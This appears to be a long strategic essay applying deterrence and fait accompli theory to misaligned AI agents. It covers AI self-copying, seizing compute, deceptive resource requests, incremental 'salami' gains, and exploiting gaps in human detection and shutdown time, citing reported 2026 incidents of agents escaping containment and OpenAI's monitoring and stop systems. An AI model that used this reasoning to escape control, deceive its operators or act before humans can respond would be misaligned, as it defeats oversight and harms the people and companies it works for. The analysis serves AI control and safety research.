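Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that Railway first indicated that PocketOS's data was unrecoverable, then restored it, apparently in full. An AI that deliberately deleted data could also wrongly believe it was unrecoverable, so a secret backup limits the damage but doesn't discourage the attempt. Announcing the backup might discourage the attempt, but would also show the AI what else it needs to destroy.

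Delay can also make recovery more destructive. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent changed a file and someone else then edited another paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed the agent's change but also erased the later edit every time. A method that compared the versions could preserve the later edit, but when both edits affected the same line, it made no change and left the conflict unresolved. The longer people work with what an AI has changed, the more of their own work they may have to destroy to reverse it, so C can rise while r falls.

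### Who has the last chance to avoid a clash

Completing the act also changes which side has to make the painful decision. *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of Schelling's *Arms and Influence*, explains this with the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance". Before a road accident, there may be a moment when one driver can no longer stop but the other can still turn aside. The law holds the second driver responsible because that driver had the last clear chance to prevent the crash. Schelling argues that in strategy, this situation often favors the driver who can't stop. If both sides dread a collision, the advantage tends to go to the one that arranges matters to its liking and leaves the other to turn aside.

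Schelling illustrates this with a remark attributed to the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, who liked to say that Berlin was not worth a war. When someone reminded him that it was not worth a war to him either, he replied, "you are the ones that have to cross a frontier." Both sides feared war equally, but Berlin lay on the Soviet side of the border, so the West would have had to make the dangerous move.

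A deterrent threat gives its target the last clear chance to avoid a harmful outcome. Under the company's rule, the agent must choose between not copying itself and triggering its own shutdown. Once the copy exists, the agent has nothing more to do, and the company faces the painful choice of accepting the loss or taking a damaging step, such as pressing a foreign hosting firm to switch off a machine that other customers share.

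The United States was in this position in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. It had warned the Soviet Union against placing missiles in Cuba, and the Soviets did so anyway. As Schelling describes it, President Kennedy could no longer deter and had to turn to compellence. The missiles could stay where they were, so Kennedy had to make the next move. He ordered a naval blockade. Once the American ships were in place they could wait, while the Soviet Union had to decide whether its own ships would sail into them. This gave the Soviets back the last clear chance to avoid a clash.

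It could do so only because Moscow could recall its ships by radio, and the crisis could end only because the missiles could be removed. Humans might have a similar option against an escaped copy of an AI. If they blocked the account that pays for its server, the copy would have to risk exposing itself or lose the machine. They have no such option once a secret is published, because the AI has nothing left to stop or give back. Schelling observes that when an act is "once-for-all", a failure of deterrence is final. If the act takes time, the defender can still resist after it has begun and show that the threat was real.

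In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling argues that the best defense against a threat is to carry out the act before anyone threatens to punish it, because the other party then has neither an incentive nor a commitment to retaliate. AI companies are exposed to this tactic because they can't write rules against acts they haven't thought of.

Schelling points out that even when a threat was made before the act, the incentive to carry it out disappears once the act is done, and both sides may then want a way out. A loosely worded rule provides one. Suppose a company threatens to retrain an agent if it copies itself, and the agent instead leaves detailed notes on a public website. If the company would rather not retrain it, it can decide that the notes didn't count as copying. An agent that foresaw this would take the rule less seriously from the start.

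### Punishing to prevent the next theft

The main reply to this argument is that it counts only the present loss. Reprisals after the fact cannot undo the deed, as Schelling acknowledges, but they can leave the offender with a net loss and so weaken the incentive next time. Let F be the future harm that humans expect to prevent by sanctioning now. They will sanction if

C < r × H + F.

Suppose that nothing is recoverable, so r is 0, and C is still 4. If the humans do nothing, there is an 80 percent chance of another theft that would cost them 10. If they sanction, the chance falls by 50 percentage points, to 30 percent. F is therefore half of 10, or 5, which is more than C, so they sanction even though they recover nothing.

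The same reasoning helps against an AI that takes only a little at a time. If humans lose 3 from each theft and 4 from imposing each sanction, no single theft is worth a response. But if one sanction would prevent the next five thefts, F is 15 and the sanction is well worth imposing.

Part of F may come from disabling the thief. An AI that humans have shut down cannot steal again, even if no other system learns from the shutdown. Humans would have this reason to carry out the threat even if they did not care about their reputation.

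The rest of F comes from the lesson, which may matter most to parties other than the thief. Schelling argues that the main reason for many American Cold War commitments was that they depended on one another, since the Soviet Union would not believe that the United States would react in one place if it had failed to react in another. A company might likewise retrain an agent whose copy had already escaped, because it runs thousands of other agents that could learn what had happened.

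If the agent cares only that some copy keeps pursuing its goal, it loses little when the company retrains the original. The other agents would learn that copying succeeds and that the company can't do much about it, so the sanction might make another attempt more likely.

There must also be a next round. Schelling writes that a party can stake its reputation on a threat only if there is "continuity between the present and subsequent issues". The first act may destroy that continuity. One escaped copy may be all the AI needs if that copy can make others that humans cannot reach. Or the act may leave humans unable to prevent or punish anything the AI does later. In either case F is zero for that AI, and unless other AIs are watching, the condition is again C < r × H. If the loss is also unrecoverable, no response with a positive C is worth making.

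The reply therefore works well for moderate thefts that an AI might repeat, but badly for a single decisive one. An escaped copy that humans can still find and switch off is an intermediate case, because stopping it would prevent further harm.

A similar problem arises when both sides know which round will be the last. Suppose the humans can't recover anything the AI steals, and both sides know it will have exactly two chances to steal. After the second theft there are no later thefts to prevent, so the humans won't punish it, and the AI will steal. Since punishing the first theft wouldn't prevent the second, the humans won't punish the first either. The same reasoning applies to twenty rounds. Game theorists call this the chain-store paradox, after an example about a chain of shops that faces a series of local competitors.

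The paradox depends on both sides being certain of the number of rounds, and on the AI being certain that humans consider only what they stand to gain or lose. If the AI thinks humans might punish out of anger or on principle, an early punishment can sustain that belief, and F is no longer zero. Most relationships also have no known end, but a relationship with an AI model does if the company announces the model's retirement date.

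For acts that happen only once, Schelling suggests attaching small penalties to the steps that lead up to them. To protect a dog from a man who wants to kick it, he would threaten a modest punishment for each step the man takes toward it. An agent that intends to copy itself may first have to find a password, rent a server and open a connection. All of these steps are reversible, and penalizing the first could still deter the later ones. (Thompson's solution for a single encounter also has humans act early, by withholding output before there is anything to steal.) But small penalties work only if humans can respond between steps. If the agent takes all three steps within a minute, humans have no more chance to intervene than if it had taken one.

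## Whether an AI would take and not bargain

An agent that can take what it wants within a minute could also bargain for it. The main reason to expect an AI to take is that states usually do, but this is good evidence only to the extent that an AI's reasons would be similar to those of states.

### Why states grab before they ask

Altman gives four reasons why a state may prefer seizing land to demanding it. The target may not believe a threat, since a bluffing government tries to sound as determined as a serious one. A demand gives up the advantage of surprise. It can also make the challenger look weak, because a state that could take the land would seem to have no need to ask. And defenders often refuse until the challenger proves it will fight, so the challenger has to act anyway, but against a prepared opponent.

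An AI would probably have at least as much trouble as a government in getting its threats believed. It can make a threat without giving anything up, and people who have seen chatbots produce alarming text on request could easily mistake the threat for a malfunction. Humans can test an AI's threats in a way that governments can't test each other's, by running the same model in thousands of test situations and seeing how often it follows through. But those tests might also show them how to stop the AI.

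In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) studied how language models handle threats from one another. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and chose an action that could differ from it. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of 268 nuclear-level actions, a category ranging from alerts to strikes. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession.

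Disbelief does not fully explain these failures. Two copies of Claude that rated each other highly credible reached the nuclear level by the fourth turn and finished the game by the seventh. Two copies of GPT-5.2 that also rated each other highly credible played for all 40 turns. So a threat can fail even when the other side believes it, which is another reason not to rely on threats. But the models were acting as heads of state in games against other models, so the results are weak evidence of whether a company's managers would give in to an AI.

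Surprise may be more valuable to an AI than to a state. A defender needs days or weeks to garrison an island but can revoke an agent's password in a minute, so even a short warning could ruin the agent's attempt. An article in War on the Rocks that applies the idea to cyberspace argues that a fait accompli fails in execution only if the defender anticipates it, while coercion can also fail because the demand is ambiguous or the threat isn't credible. An unanticipated attempt can still fail for technical reasons, such as a full disk when an agent tries to copy data. But an agent that makes a demand first takes a risk it could have avoided by acting without warning.

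One of Payne's games shows how much surprise can matter. GPT-5.2 had shown restraint for 18 turns, and on the last turn before a deadline, Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would stop short of nuclear weapons. GPT-5.2 instead chose a large nuclear campaign, and a random accident built into the simulation escalated it to all-out war. Payne leaves open whether GPT-5.2 had planned to exploit its reputation.

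Asking would also give humans evidence about an AI's strength. *Making deals with early schemers*, a proposal from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, suggests compensating misaligned AIs that help make later, more dangerous systems safe. According to a summary of the proposal, AIs powerful enough to take over would probably refuse such deals, while weaker ones might accept for lack of better options. Humans could then infer that an AI that asks is probably weak, and offer it less. They would also hear mostly from AIs that can't take what they want, so even if a company has never received a demand, some of its agents may still want something.

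A defender that insists on proof before believing a threat puts an AI in a harder position than a state. In Payne's simulation, the few threats that deterred came from players that had already shown by their actions that they would follow through. A government can mass troops on a border to back up a threat, and it still has the troops if the threat fails. An AI under human control that deletes one database to show that it could delete the rest reveals itself to the company, which may then switch it off.

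### What a demand would reveal

States seldom need to hide what they want. Argentina had claimed the Falklands for about 150 years before it landed there, so only the timing of the landing was a surprise. Colas (2022) notes in *Defining and Deterring Faits Accomplis* that governments make historical claims to territory, even ones that convince nobody abroad, to signal how much they value it. A misaligned AI may need to keep its aim secret, and a demand would reveal it.

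An AI that asks for what it wants runs a risk that no state faces, because the company can try to retrain it to stop wanting it. Britain could refuse to give Argentina the Falklands, but it couldn't make Argentina stop wanting them. Other copies of the same model probably share the AI's aim, so one agent's demand could lead the company to retrain them all. The AI could therefore lose far more by asking than it could gain.

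An AI that tries to bargain might also get little in return. A reader's comment on *Making deals with early schemers* suggests that revealing misalignment is so damaging to an AI that it might avoid even thinking about a deal where humans could see its reasoning. The comment adds that the AI may have no evidence of its misalignment that would convince skeptics. The AI also has trouble judging human offers, because an offer of payment for a confession could be sincere or could be a test that leads to retraining. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* describes AIs as vulnerable because humans have so much control over them, including over what they see.

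These drawbacks apply mainly to an AI that humans still control. Ransomware gangs, which encrypt a company's files and sell back access, routinely make demands without revealing who they are. An AI with a copy of itself on servers that nobody can identify could do the same. An AI therefore has the most reason to take without bargaining when the act would put it out of human reach, and less reason to do so for whatever it wants afterwards.

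An AI can also ask for what it wants without revealing why. Agents routinely request passwords, computing power and money for the jobs they do. One that wants computing power for its own purposes can say that a customer's job needs it. If the company agrees, the agent gets the computing power without seizing it or threatening anybody, and the company believes it has made an ordinary business decision. This kind of deception may well be a misaligned AI's easiest option. A comparison between land grabs and coerced cessions leaves it out, presumably because governments don't routinely hand over territory.

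### Two causes in Tarar's model

In 2016 the political scientist Ahmer Tarar published a formal model of the choice between seizing and bargaining. *Faits Accomplis in the Shadow of Shifting Power* (Hastey 2020) describes the model as a dispute between two states over something divisible that one of them holds. The other state can open negotiations or try to seize part of it, and the balance of power stays fixed. The two causes of a fait accompli in the model are uncertainty about whether a seizure is feasible and a first-strike advantage.

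Suppose an AI agent wants a block of computing power that is worth 10 to it and 10 to the company that owns it. If the agent grabs the block without warning, it has an 80 percent chance of succeeding and loses 10 if it fails. The grab therefore has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 to the agent. The company loses 3 to disruption whether or not the grab succeeds, so its expected loss is 0.8 × 10 + 3 = 11. Both would do better if the company handed over 70 percent of the block, because the agent would get 7 instead of 6 and the company would lose 7 instead of 11.

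A first-strike advantage can prevent this deal. To negotiate, the agent has to reveal what it wants. The company can then spend 1 on better security, which cuts the chance of a successful grab to 20 percent. The grab is now worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 10 = −6, so the agent won't attempt it, and the company no longer has any reason to give up 7. The company might have promised beforehand to honor a deal, but once the agent has asked, breaking the promise saves it 6. The agent foresees this, so it grabs without asking.

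Jackson (2016), in *Grappling with the Fait Accompli*, summarizes Tarar's argument similarly, saying that the taker doesn't believe the defender will refrain from preparations that would defeat the seizure or make it harder to carry out. Powell (2006) likewise treats first-strike advantages as a commitment problem, in which a bargain can fail because one side can't bind itself to keep it. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* suggests favoring deals that both sides can complete and verify soon, so less depends on long-term promises. But in the example, the company gains from breaking its promise as soon as the agent speaks, so even a quick deal may come too late.

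Uncertainty about which agents are capable of the grab can block the deal even if the company could bind itself not to improve its security. Suppose only one agent in ten is capable, but all ten would ask for computing power if asking worked. The company loses 7 each time it gives an agent what it asks for. If it refuses them all, it loses an average of only 1.1 per agent, since a tenth of them will impose a loss of 11. The company therefore refuses, and the capable agent makes the grab.

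Goldstein argues that information failures and commitment problems are especially likely between humans and AI. AI capabilities are hard to measure, AI systems are hard to interpret, and humans and AIs may analyze the same information differently.

Fear of being attacked first could also push an AI that would rather cooperate into acting. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* describes a game in which humans choose whether to trust the AI or preempt it, and the AI chooses whether to cooperate or fight. If the AI would gain more from peace than from a successful fight, it cooperates as long as humans trust it. But the game has a second stable outcome in which each side attacks because it expects the other to.

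### Where the comparison with states is weaker

Altman and Lee find that many land grabs are driven by a desire to improve a government's image or advance an officer's career, and a negotiated transfer might do much less for either. An AI may not share these motives. If it only wants computing power, it has no reason to care whether it takes it or bargains for it, so it might accept a bargain that a government would find humiliating. An AI that needs to hide its aims would also prefer not to be seen seizing anything.

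Kofman (2020), in *Getting the Fait Accompli Problem Right in U.S. Strategy*, criticizes defense planners for inferring what Russia and China intend from the weapons they have. Kofman argues that faits accomplis depend much more on the interests at stake and the value of the prize to the taker than on the military balance. An AI's ability to seize a data center in seconds is similarly not evidence that it would do so, though it is easy to make that mistake.

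Kofman and Altman both observe that states mostly seize land where ownership or the border is unclear. Computing power and bank accounts mostly have undisputed owners, who may be more willing to defend them than a government is to fight over an empty islet. It would therefore be wrong to assume that humans would accept an AI's seizures as often as states have accepted the loss of remote land.

### A limited gain or a takeover

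A fait accompli relies on the victim being unwilling to escalate. An AI takeover would leave humans unable to respond, so it would be brute force rather than a fait accompli. A victim that expects to lose everything also gains nothing by holding back, which supports Altman's view that the fait accompli does not suit unlimited aims.

Kofman objects to calling a Russian conquest of the Baltic states or a Chinese invasion of Taiwan a fait accompli, because these would be large wars against opponents who would surely fight. The essence of the strategy, Kofman writes, is "winning without fighting because you expect the other side not to show up."

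By that standard, much of the writing on AI catastrophe concerns brute force. For example, the self-sufficient rogue system that *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* describes would not need humans to be reluctant to fight. Kofman argues that deterring large-scale conquest would be easier and cheaper than deterring real faits accomplis. This may not hold for AI, because an AI planning a takeover could fully believe that humans would fight and still expect them to lose.

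The boundary is harder to draw when a small gain makes the next one easier. Kofman notes that modern great powers generally use faits accomplis to improve their strategic position rather than to take territory. Examples are the Soviet missiles in Cuba and the Russian troops who occupied Pristina airport in Kosovo in 1999 before the peacekeeping force arrived. Jackson adds Egypt's nationalization of the Suez Canal in 1956, which involved neither territory nor a threat. These cases are closer than the seizure of an islet to what an AI might do, because an AI would mostly want extra copies or computing power for what it could do with them later.

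An AI with unlimited aims could make a series of limited gains, as *Salami Tactics* describes expanding states doing. Each step would be a fait accompli as long as humans could still reverse it but preferred not to. The step that left humans unable to respond would be brute force, and they might not recognize it when it came.

Secrecy makes it harder for an AI to keep a limited gain. Governments that lose an islet can often use the taker's public claims to guess where the taker will stop. But humans who discover an unauthorized copy of an AI don't know what the AI wants, so they may respond even to a small theft for fear of more. The AI might then have to convince them that it wanted nothing more, which would bring back the problem of making them believe it.

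### Kuwait in 1990

Whether an act is limited can depend on the observer. In July 1990 Iraq massed troops near Kuwait and demanded money and changes in oil policy. Kuwait did not give in, and many governments thought Saddam Hussein was bluffing. On August 2 Iraq invaded and overran the country. Colas, following Altman, counts this as one of only four cases since 1945 in which one state used brute force to absorb another.

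The United States lost none of its own territory or its ability to fight when Iraq invaded Kuwait, and it had no treaty obligation to defend Kuwait. About a week before the invasion, the American ambassador had told Saddam that her government took no position on his border dispute with Kuwait. If he expected Washington to protest and then accept the result, the invasion was brute force against Kuwait but an attempted fait accompli toward the United States. It failed in early 1991, when an American-led coalition drove Iraq out.

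Kofman would resist this reading. He has called the idea of conquering an American ally as a fait accompli against the United States a "confection". His objection is persuasive when the invader plans to fight off American forces. It is weaker for Kuwait if Saddam expected the Americans to stay away, because Kofman says that bet is what defines a fait accompli.

An AI could put humans in the same position. Suppose it takes over a cloud-computing firm, changes every password and locks out the staff, but keeps the customers' websites running. The firm has suffered brute force, because it can no longer respond. Outsiders still could: the power company could cut off the electricity, network operators could disconnect the data centers, and police could enter the buildings. But each of these actions would shut down the customers' websites, perhaps including a hospital's booking system. The AI would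 be betting that outsiders would rather leave it in control.

The firm's own threats are useless in this case, so deterrence depends on the outsiders. They would have to make their threat clear beforehand, which the United States did not do over Kuwait. They would also have to remain independent of the firm. If the power company and the police needed software that ran on the firm's computers to respond, the AI's seizure of the firm could disable them too. The AI would then have used brute force against the outsiders as well as the firm.

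The AI case also differs in timing. The coalition took more than five months to assemble, and Iraq's army was still in Kuwait when the coalition attacked. An AI could use even a much shorter delay to move copies of itself to other firms.

### What an AI can take and what humans must give it

Land suits the fait accompli because an army can hold it without the former owner's cooperation. The things an AI might want vary a good deal in how much of that cooperation it would need to hold them.

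| What the AI wants | How it might get it alone | What it still needs from humans |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Copy the files | Nothing |
| Copies of itself | Transfer its files to outside servers | Hardware and electricity |
| Computing power | Break into machines or rent them with stolen money | Owners who leave the machines running |
| Money | Transfer it from an account | Banks and sellers that honor the payment |
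| Legal standing | Forge a record | Courts and officials who accept its rights |
| Trust | Deceive people | Their continued belief |
| Human labor | Seize what people have already made | People who go on working |

Data is the clearest case of something an AI could take without bargaining, because the theft is complete once the AI has a copy. Stolen money is harder to keep, since a bank can sometimes reverse a transfer and a seller can refuse to deal with the thief. Legal standing depends even more on other people. An AI could control what it had seized without others accepting its right to it, as with Russia in Crimea.

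A quick seizure can't capture future labor, because that labor hasn't happened yet. Thompson bases a version of the trade-or-steal game on this fact. In it, the AI is too strong to punish and has only one chance to steal. Humans move first and choose whether to produce a large surplus of zinc or only enough for themselves. They know the AI would steal a surplus, so they don't produce one. If the AI wants more zinc than they have, it must pay in advance and wait.

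Whether the AI pays for the zinc in advance depends on how patient it is. Suppose receiving the zinc now is worth 10 to the AI, and ignoring humans and looking elsewhere is worth 6. The AI will pay in advance if it values a delivery in the next period at 60 percent or more of an immediate one. So even an AI with no goodwill toward humans might choose to bargain for something it couldn't seize.

An AI might also force people to work. Thompson argues that an AI that enslaved humans would, if it were patient, still provide food, healthcare and education where these raised output. The AI would have to keep compelling people who could slow down or refuse. This is coercion, which has all the difficulties of making threats work and cannot be accomplished by a single fast action.

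An AI that wants several of these things may have to choose among them. An AI that stole a company's data could lose the trust that gave it access to the company's money, and one that hoped for legal rights would not help its case by seizing a data center. These are reasons to bargain, or at least to avoid open theft, but they weaken as an AI needs less from people. An AI that could run power stations and chip factories with robots would have little use for human labor. Thompson points out that a self-sufficient AI would also have little reason to steal from humans, though it might still do them great harm as a side effect of pursuing its own goals.

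## How fast AI systems act and how long humans take to respond

An AI that would rather take something than bargain for it has to finish before anyone stops it, so its success depends as much on the people watching it as on its own speed. The agent in the opening example easily finishes in time because copying itself takes a few minutes and the employee checks the logs once a day. If the employee checked every minute, the same agent would probably fail.

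### The four parts of response time

Response time begins when the act begins. Detection lasts until somebody notices that something is wrong. Attribution is the work of finding out which system is responsible. People then have to decide what to do, and execution is the time they take to do it. If the AI needs time A to complete its act, humans face a gap when

A < detection + attribution + decision + execution.

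Suppose the company takes 6 hours to notice unusual network traffic, 12 hours to trace it to one of its agents, and 24 hours to get its engineers, lawyers and account managers to agree on shutting that agent down. The shutdown itself takes 35 seconds, so the total is about 42 hours. If the shutdown used to take two hours, speeding it up has cut the total by less than 5 percent, from 44 hours to 42, and an agent that needs 36 hours can still finish before the shutdown. Halving the decision time would save 12 hours, about six times as much as the faster shutdown saved.

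This sum can overstate the delay, because people can sometimes skip a step. The company could cut every agent's outgoing connection without knowing which one was responsible, which would save 12 hours. But it can't skip attribution if it wants to punish, since retraining the wrong agent would give the guilty one no reason to behave. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* makes the same point about states, arguing that an aggressor is deterred only if it thinks it might get caught.

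The sum can also understate the problem, because responding may stop being worthwhile long before the AI has finished. In the earlier example, with a loss of 10 and a response that cost 4, responding was worthwhile only while humans could still save more than 40 percent of what was at stake. If an agent steals customer records at a steady rate for ten hours, responding stops being worthwhile after six. Someone ready to act in the seventh hour would do better not to, even though the theft is still under way. If the agent is copying a model instead, part of it is probably useless to the thief, so the company can prevent almost the whole loss until the last few minutes.

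An AI can satisfy the inequality without being quick. If an agent spends three weeks on a theft that nobody notices for a month, it finishes before humans respond, so the theft counts as machine-speed action even though a human thief could have worked at the same pace.

Decisions are slow partly because most alarms are false. Suppose one alert in twenty is genuine, and a company loses 10 units if it ignores a genuine alert and 1 unit if it halts an agent's work. If it halted the agent on every alert, it would lose 1 unit each time to prevent an average loss of 0.5, so it would do better to investigate first. But an agent that needs less time than the investigation takes can finish before the company decides whether to halt it.

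### When trading programs outran their owners

Stock markets provide some of the best-documented cases of automated systems acting faster than the people responsible for them. The trading programs had no aims of their own and nobody was trying to deter them, so these cases are evidence only about response time.

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, US stock indexes that were already down more than 4 percent fell another 5 to 6 percent within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, published that September by the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, gives a central role to an investment fund's program for selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold at a fixed share of recent trading volume, whatever the price. Other programs were rapidly trading the contracts back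 and forth, which raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. It finished in about 20 minutes. An earlier sale of similar size by the same fund, with people handling part of the trading, took more than five hours.

People noticed the crash almost immediately, because anybody with a screen could watch prices fall. Regulators took nearly five months to explain it, and only in 2015 did American prosecutors charge a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to it by placing orders he meant to cancel. The futures market stopped falling after the exchange's computers automatically suspended trading for five seconds. The computers acted sooner than any group of people could have agreed to suspend trading.

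Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, installed new software on seven of its eight order-routing servers but missed the eighth. On August 1, 2012, old code on that server became active again. In the first 45 minutes of trading, Knight's system sent more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The firm lost more than $460 million.

According to the SEC's 2013 order against Knight, the firm's computers sent 97 emails mentioning an error connected with the fault in the roughly hour and a half before the market opened. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and the staff did not act on them. Once the orders were going out, the staff could tell that something was wrong but could not locate the fault. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working properly, which made those servers malfunction too.

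The technical warning therefore came early enough, but no one took it as a warning. The attempted repair also shows that simply responding faster can be risky, because a company that guesses wrong about which of its agents is misbehaving might shut down the one watching the others.

How much traders could recover afterwards depended on which trades the exchanges canceled, not on how fast the losses occurred. After the 2010 crash, the exchanges canceled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 percent above or below those of moments earlier. After Knight's failure, the New York Stock Exchange canceled trades in only six stocks, and Knight had to bear most of its losses. An act that finishes before humans respond leaves them worse off mainly when it can't be undone in a similar way.

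### How quickly AI agents work

In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Anthropic's model Claude against about thirty organizations and succeeded against a small number. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work and that people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. At its busiest the AI made thousands of requests, often several per second. It also sometimes overstated its findings or made them up, so the attackers had to check its work.

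Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and spent the next ten days working out its extent, banning accounts as it found them. The fair comparison is between those ten days and the time the attackers needed to reach their goal. Each request took the AI a fraction of a second but achieved very little. The attackers must have needed much longer than that to reach their goal, if only because people had to approve the main steps.

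Suppose a team of AI agents needs 12 hours to get into a company's systems and copy its salary records. If the company takes 42 hours to respond, the agents would finish while its staff were still working out who was responsible. But a company that responds within an hour would leave them less than a tenth of the time they need. Whether the gap exists therefore depends on how fast the defender responds as well as how fast the agents act.

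In January 2024, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre forecast in *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years, mainly by improving techniques that attackers already used. The forecast was about people using AI, so it concerns what AI makes possible and not what an AI would choose to do.

Persistence may matter as much as speed. Suppose a defender has a 99 percent chance of stopping each attempt in time. If an AI makes 100 independent attempts, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. A human intruder might give up long before the hundredth attempt, but an AI would have less reason to if its early failures went unnoticed or unpunished.

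Defenders also have AI. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a set of policy proposals from October 2026, argues that the capabilities that speed up attacks also help defenders detect intrusions and respond to them. It calls the present a "defender's window", a brief period in which defenders may have the advantage. If the proposals are right about these capabilities, AI is shortening both the time an attack takes and the time defenders need to respond, and it is hard to predict which will shrink faster.

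### Noticing an act and tracing it

Several incidents in 2026 suggest that detecting and attributing an AI's actions can take far longer than the actions themselves. In July, thousands of agents that OpenAI was testing escaped the environment meant to contain them, and hundreds took part in an attack on another AI company, Hugging Face. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that OpenAI discovered the attack on July 20 and moved to shut it down. OpenAI has since acknowledged dozens of other incidents in which its agents took unauthorized actions across the internet.

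One of these involved an Australian government website for health insurance statistics. An agent bypassed its restrictions in June, and according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the authorities heard about it only in September. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed individual patient records. If the agent had been seeking something from that site, it would have had about three months before the owners could respond.

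Outsiders found some of the evidence. Transluce, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported that agents apparently belonging to OpenAI had tried and failed to break into a US Department of Education website. Condon (2026) notes in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI had not confirmed this, and that the department found no evidence of any effect on its site or databases. The conditions for attribution were favorable because the suspected source was a known company with records of its own systems. If the source were an unauthorized copy on a rented server, investigators would have no such company to ask.

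An AI developer can see what its models write and do, but only if it monitors them, whereas a victim sees only what reaches its own systems. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, OpenAI acknowledges that its earlier monitoring did not cover every training run or other use of its models with tools. An agent outside that coverage might never have been detected.

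The new monitoring starts with simple detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token, or small piece of text, it produces. They pass anything suspicious to more sophisticated automated investigators. Shortening detection this way takes substantial extra computing, which OpenAI estimates at roughly 20 percent of what the monitored model uses.

For the most serious alerts, OpenAI now also expects its safety, security and research teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A dispute among the staff therefore can't prolong the decision indefinitely. A company that had to prove an alert was genuine before pausing could spend days doing so.

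### OpenAI's pause and its 35-second stop

On September 20, 2026, soon after OpenAI introduced its new arrangements, a research model that was not supposed to have internet access reached a public chatbot while working on an information search. TechSpot reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. An automatic shutdown should have followed but did not, and the model kept running for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it manually.

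The table compares this response with OpenAI's August targets and with the imaginary company's 42 hours.

| Part of response time | Imaginary company | OpenAI's targets, August 2026 | Incident of September 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 6 hours | Alert within 30 minutes of the monitor finding something | 15 minutes |
| Attribution | 12 hours | Little needed for its own monitored jobs | Little needed |
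| Decision | 24 hours | Up to 30 minutes for the most serious alerts | 3 minutes until a person acknowledged the alert |
| Execution | 35 seconds | No figure | About 2.5 hours, including any further time to decide |
| Total | About 42 hours | About 1 hour plus execution | About 2 hours 48 minutes |

The August target for detection is measured from when the monitor finds something, not from when the model acts, so the real delay could be longer than the delay in the table.

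OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after the incident and announced the pause on September 25. It had already paused some training for two weeks in the summer, after the attack on Hugging Face. Condon reports that OpenAI promised to resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again as AI developed. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that training restarted on October 1, after 11 days. The pause gave OpenAI time to repair its controls but came too late to affect the incident itself.

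In November, OpenAI described the system it now uses to stop models. *Control Room* reports that the system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Because the 35 seconds start after that decision, the system shortens execution but not the other three parts of the response.

A quick stop would achieve almost nothing for the imaginary company. It might have helped a great deal in the September incident, because most of the delay came after a person had acknowledged the alert. If that person had ordered a stop at once and it had taken 35 seconds, the model would have run for under 19 minutes instead of about 168. A quick stop helps more when the earlier steps are short, and OpenAI had already made them short.

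Even a 19-minute response would have been too slow to stop the first message to the chatbot, which presumably took seconds. If the model had sent a secret in that message, humans would have been too late to stop it.

*OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, describes how OpenAI's Control Room system stops jobs. Each time a job requests more output from the model, the system checks whether the job still has permission to run and refuses the request if someone has ordered the job stopped. A stop can take up to 35 seconds because the system briefly stores earlier permissions. If the system fails or someone tampers with it, it refuses every request until it is working again. It covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, while public services have separate arrangements.

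The method works because an agent on OpenAI's computers can't take its next step without more output from the model. A copy on somebody else's server would not need OpenAI to supply that output, and refusing to supply it can't recall a message the agent has already sent. The 35 seconds are therefore the time needed to stop an agent that is still under control, and stopping everything it has set in motion may take much longer.

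OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, sets out separate safeguards for research, use inside the company and public release. 日本時事新聞's Japanese news report on it, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), adds that OpenAI now trains its models without an internet connection and that monitoring automatically stops a job if a model reaches the internet. The automatic stop shortens the response time, and the lack of a connection gives people more time to respond because a model would have to find a way out before it could do anything outside.

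### Fast thinking and slow achievement

A skeptic could accept these figures and still doubt that AI will outpace people at anything important. Producing text quickly is not the same as finishing a large job, and large jobs still take AI agents days. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), the programmer Jarred Sumner describes moving Bun, a software project of about 535,000 lines, to the programming language Rust. The work took 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude.

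Eleven days (264 hours) is very fast for such a job, but if an agent had started a project of that size without permission, even the company that took 42 hours to respond would have stopped it about nine days before it finished. Improving capabilities will probably shorten such projects, but for now an attentive company has ample time to intervene in one this large.

The objection is stronger when an AI has to wait for something other than its own thinking. Suppose a project requires 20 days of thought followed by 80 days of waiting for parts to arrive and tests to finish. Thinking a hundred times faster cuts the 20 days to about five hours, but the project still takes more than 80 days. Speeding up a short part of a long process hardly changes the total, which is also why the 35-second stop does little for the imaginary company.

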